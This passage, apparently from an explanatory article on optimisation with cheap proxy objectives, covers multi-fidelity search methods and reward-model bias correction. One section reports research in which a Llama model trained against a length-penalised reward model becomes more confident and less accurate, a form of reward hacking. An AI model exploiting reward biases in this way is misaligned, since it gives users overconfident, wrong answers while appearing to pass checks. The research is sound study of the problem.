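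The condition doesn't depend on where the proxy peaks. The proxy with error 2(x − 5) peaks at speed 6, but its error has a constant slope, so δ is zero and a single correction turns it into the true objective up to a constant. Such proxies can be easy to find. When fitting a linear formula by least squares, for example, the curvature of the objective depends only on the inputs, so you can build a proxy with δ = 0 without labelled examples.

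For a true objective with a definite minimum curvature μ, the number of true slope measurements needed to bring the average regret below ε grows roughly as

1 + δ/μ + σ²/(με)

apart from a logarithmic factor, where σ² is the variance of the noise in each measurement. A proxy with similar curvature shrinks the middle term, which would otherwise depend on the curvature of the true objective. It does nothing for the last term. If noise in the true measurements is the main difficulty, even an excellent proxy saves little in this scheme.

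### When a cheap model slows the search

A fast, approximate model is most useful far from the true optimum, where it only has to indicate roughly the right direction. Close to the optimum, the remaining gains are small and the fast model's error can easily exceed them. Dixon, Bomarito and colleagues point out in *BISTRO* (2025) that a plain quadratic fitted to the accurate model can then locate the peak better than a corrected fast model, in which case running the fast model wastes time.

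They demonstrated the problem on a noisy test function of one variable, where evaluating the proxy takes a tenth as much computation as evaluating the accurate function. They compared their method, BISTRO, with two existing trust-region searches, one that used only the accurate function and one that used both functions.

| Cheap function | BISTRO's speed relative to the accurate-only search | BISTRO's speed relative to the search that used both |
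|---|---|---|
| Very different from the accurate one | 2.8 times as fast | 28.4 times as fast |
| Similar to the accurate one | 3 times as fast | 3 times as fast |

In the first row, access to the low-fidelity function made the existing search about ten times slower. This is an extreme case, because that function is essentially the accurate one turned upside down, stretched and tilted. But even the low-fidelity function that was similar to the accurate one did not speed up the existing search. Dixon and colleagues tuned BISTRO's settings for this problem, which may partly explain its lead, but the tuning doesn't affect the comparison between the other two.

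BISTRO uses the cheap model in two ways. At first it takes trust-region steps based on the cheap model's curvature. When a step makes the estimated objective worse, it switches to gradient steps and uses the cheap model only to reduce noise. It estimates each quantity as

(accurate average over N random draws) − (cheap average over the same N draws) + (cheap average over M other draws)

with M larger than N. The cheap model's bias enters once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign, so it cancels on average. If both models respond similarly to the random draws, much of the noise cancels too. This pays off when the variance falls by a larger factor than the cost per step rises. In one of their examples the bound on the variance fell tenfold, so the method would be worthwhile there if it made each step less than ten times as expensive.

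On a simulated space-shuttle re-entry with 20 control settings, three other methods needed 29 times as much computing as BISTRO to reach a similar result. The proxy simulator used the same physics with time steps 100 times as long, which is close to the best case for a proxy.

ASTRO-MFDF, the method in *Multi-Fidelity Stochastic Trust Region Method with Adaptive Sampling* (Ha and Mueller, 2025), keeps a score for each cheap model. The score rises when the model's proposals bring an improvement under the accurate simulation and falls when they don't. Each cheap model has its own trust region and leads the search only while its score is above a threshold.

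Their method also shows why the last part of a noisy search needs so many readings. It takes readings at each point until the standard error is below a multiple of Δ², so the number of readings grows as 1/Δ⁴, and every point needs 16 times as many each time Δ halves. The machine needs this many because a speed that is off by d loses only d², and detecting a gap of that size takes a number of readings proportional to 1/d⁴.

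How a search uses an approximate model can matter more than how well the model fits. In *Why and When Neural Networks Improve Local Approximation in Optimization*, Bian and Xie (2026) added the same kind of neural network to a basic search in different ways and ran it on 117 test problems. The basic search alone solved 67 of them to high accuracy. It solved 84 when the network only proposed candidates, which the search kept only if they improved the true objective, and 65 when the network's slope replaced the measured slope. A bad prediction wastes one measurement when the network only proposes candidates, but it sends the search in the wrong direction when the network supplies the slope.

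The network did not help a stronger search, which solved 88 problems alone and 86 with it. An existing software package solved 103 without a network. Bian and Xie conclude that a surrogate can help only by making progress that the basic method would have missed.

### Proxies that preserve order or improve with use

The methods so far need the proxy's values to be meaningful, at least after a correction. Fiegel, Gabillon and Valko (2020), in *Adaptive multi-fidelity optimization with fast learning rates*, assume only that cheaper versions of the objective approximately preserve the order of the options. Formally, for each version g there must be some increasing function h with

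|f(x) − h(g(x))| ≤ ζ for every option x

The bias ζ may differ between versions, and nobody needs to know h or ζ. A score of 2f has ζ = 0, because halving it recovers f. Training a neural network briefly can work similarly if stopping early raises every configuration's error by a similar amount.

The condition excludes proxies such as Proxy B, which scores speed 10 above speed 5 although their true values are 0 and 25 respectively. Any increasing h preserves that order, so the error at one of those speeds is at least 12.5. The bound of 2ζ therefore allows a regret of 25, which is exactly what the owner loses.

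Their algorithm, Kometo, repeatedly divides the options into smaller regions and spends more per measurement on the promising ones. It compares only scores from the same version, so it never needs to know how the scales of two versions relate. Suppose that paying c for a measurement reduces ζ to at most A/c^α. Fiegel and colleagues prove that in the worst case the regret after spending a total of Λ cannot shrink faster than

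Λ^(−1/(d + 1/α))

where d describes how many regions look nearly optimal. Kometo achieves this rate up to logarithmic factors. With d = 0 and α = 1, ten times the budget gives about a tenth of the regret. But the result depends on ζ falling towards zero as spending rises. If even the most expensive version left out half the wear, no budget would be enough.

Some proxies improve with use, such as a language-model judge that developers recalibrate with feedback. In *Beyond Static Bias*, Lu, Hong and colleagues (2026) study such proxies in a multi-armed bandit, a standard problem in which someone repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average payoffs. Each option has a cheap source of payoff estimates that may improve and an expensive source that gives the true payoff plus noise.

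The method needs a known upper limit U(n) on the total mismatch between the two sources over the first n proxy readings of an option. Apart from noise, the average of those readings is then off by at most U(n)/n. If the total never exceeds 20, because the judge's errors die out, the average is off by at most 0.2 after 100 readings and 0.1 after 200. If the judge is always off by 0.2, U(n) is 0.2n, and U(n)/n stays at 0.2 however many readings there are.

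The algorithm takes cheap readings until their random error is below a set level. It then continues with them only if a further short run, costing no more than one expensive reading, would lower the mismatch limit by enough. Otherwise it uses the expensive source. For some poor options, a bounded number of cheap readings can then replace a number of expensive ones that grows with the logarithm of the budget. However, the algorithm needs U(n), which cannot be learned from cheap readings alone. An owner who wrongly assumed that proxy B's errors disappear with use would keep trusting it.

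### Removing one bias at a time

When developers notice that a reward model favours something irrelevant, such as long answers, they often subtract an estimate of that one bias. This can make the result worse, because a proxy's errors can partly cancel each other. For example, the half-wear formula did worst with the true price, because the lower fitted price had made up for some of the missing wear.

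Lamparth and colleagues call one version of this problem reward bias substitution, in which removing one bias shifts the optimisation onto another. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against an open reward model, penalising each token (a word or part of a word) in the answer. They ran four seeds at each of three penalty strengths, including zero.

| | No length penalty | Strongest penalty |
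|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence the model stated | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separated right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the model also became more confident and much less accurate on trivia questions. Its accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change, so a developer who checked only that test and answer length would have called the correction a success. Confidence and trivia accuracy stayed the same when the model was trained without the penalty, so the penalty caused both changes.

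Lamparth and colleagues' explanation is that hedging takes extra words and that reward models tend to score confident answers higher. This is plausible, but the results don't establish it. A length penalty could discourage hedging and careful working even if the reward model's scores didn't depend on confidence. Stated confidence also rose by only 0.04 while accuracy fell by 15 points, so a shift towards confidence is at most part of what happened.

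They also tested two published methods for removing length bias on five reward models. On one set of prompts, the first method cut the average correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 when they pooled all the answers. But best-of-K selection compares answers to the same prompt, and within prompts the four strongest reward models now favoured short answers. For three of them, this bias was stronger than the original one. Selection with some reward models gave better answers than before, and with others it gave worse ones. In one case, accuracy on school maths problems fell by 3.6 points.

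Their main theorem states that no score computed on a fixed test set can tell whether removing a bias will help, even if the test set includes the true reward of every answer. A simplified version of their proof uses three features of an answer: length, confidence and accuracy. The proxy rewards all three equally, but only accuracy has true value. Each feature has variance 1 among the model's answers before training, and a KL penalty of strength 1 restrains the training. If the features are normally distributed, training raises the average of each feature by the sum of its correlations with the rewarded features, counting its correlation with itself as 1. Removing length from the reward therefore changes average accuracy by

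−(correlation between length and accuracy in the model's own answers)

Accuracy rises by 0.5 if this correlation is −0.5 and falls by 0.5 if it is +0.5. The test set is a fixed collection of answers from elsewhere, so it looks the same in both cases.

The remedy is to optimise a model against the corrected reward and examine its answers. Lamparth and colleagues recommend measuring the true reward and any other suspect features, such as confidence and flattery, with at least two different starting models. They surveyed 30 published works on removing such biases and found none that reported enough to show that a bias had been removed rather than shifted to another feature. Their standard is strict because it counts any change in another irrelevant feature, even a decrease, as a shift. A developer who cares only about the true reward needs to know only how it changed after optimisation, and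 12 of the works reported that it improved. Measuring the other features helps to explain a failure and decide what to correct next.

### Matching the remedy to the error

| Kind of error | How to recognise it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh noise | Scores change when someone scores the same option again | Average more readings, or take steps of shrinking size |
| Fixed random error | Scores stay the same on repetition but change when someone trains the proxy on new data | Use more independent training data, or average proxies trained on separate data |
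| Structural error that moves the optimum | The proxy's favourite survives retraining, but a proxy with a different mechanism ranks it lower or its measured true value is poor | Add the missing mechanism, or correct the proxy with true measurements and limit each step |
| Structural error that leaves the best option on top | Predicted and true values differ, but true measurements confirm the ranking | None needed for the choice; measure the winner if its value matters |
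| Large error in a region without data | Only true measurements in that region reveal it | Measure there before choosing an option from it, or stay within the tested range |
| Several biases that partly cancel | Removing one of them lowers the true value after optimisation | Correct them together, and measure the true value after each change |
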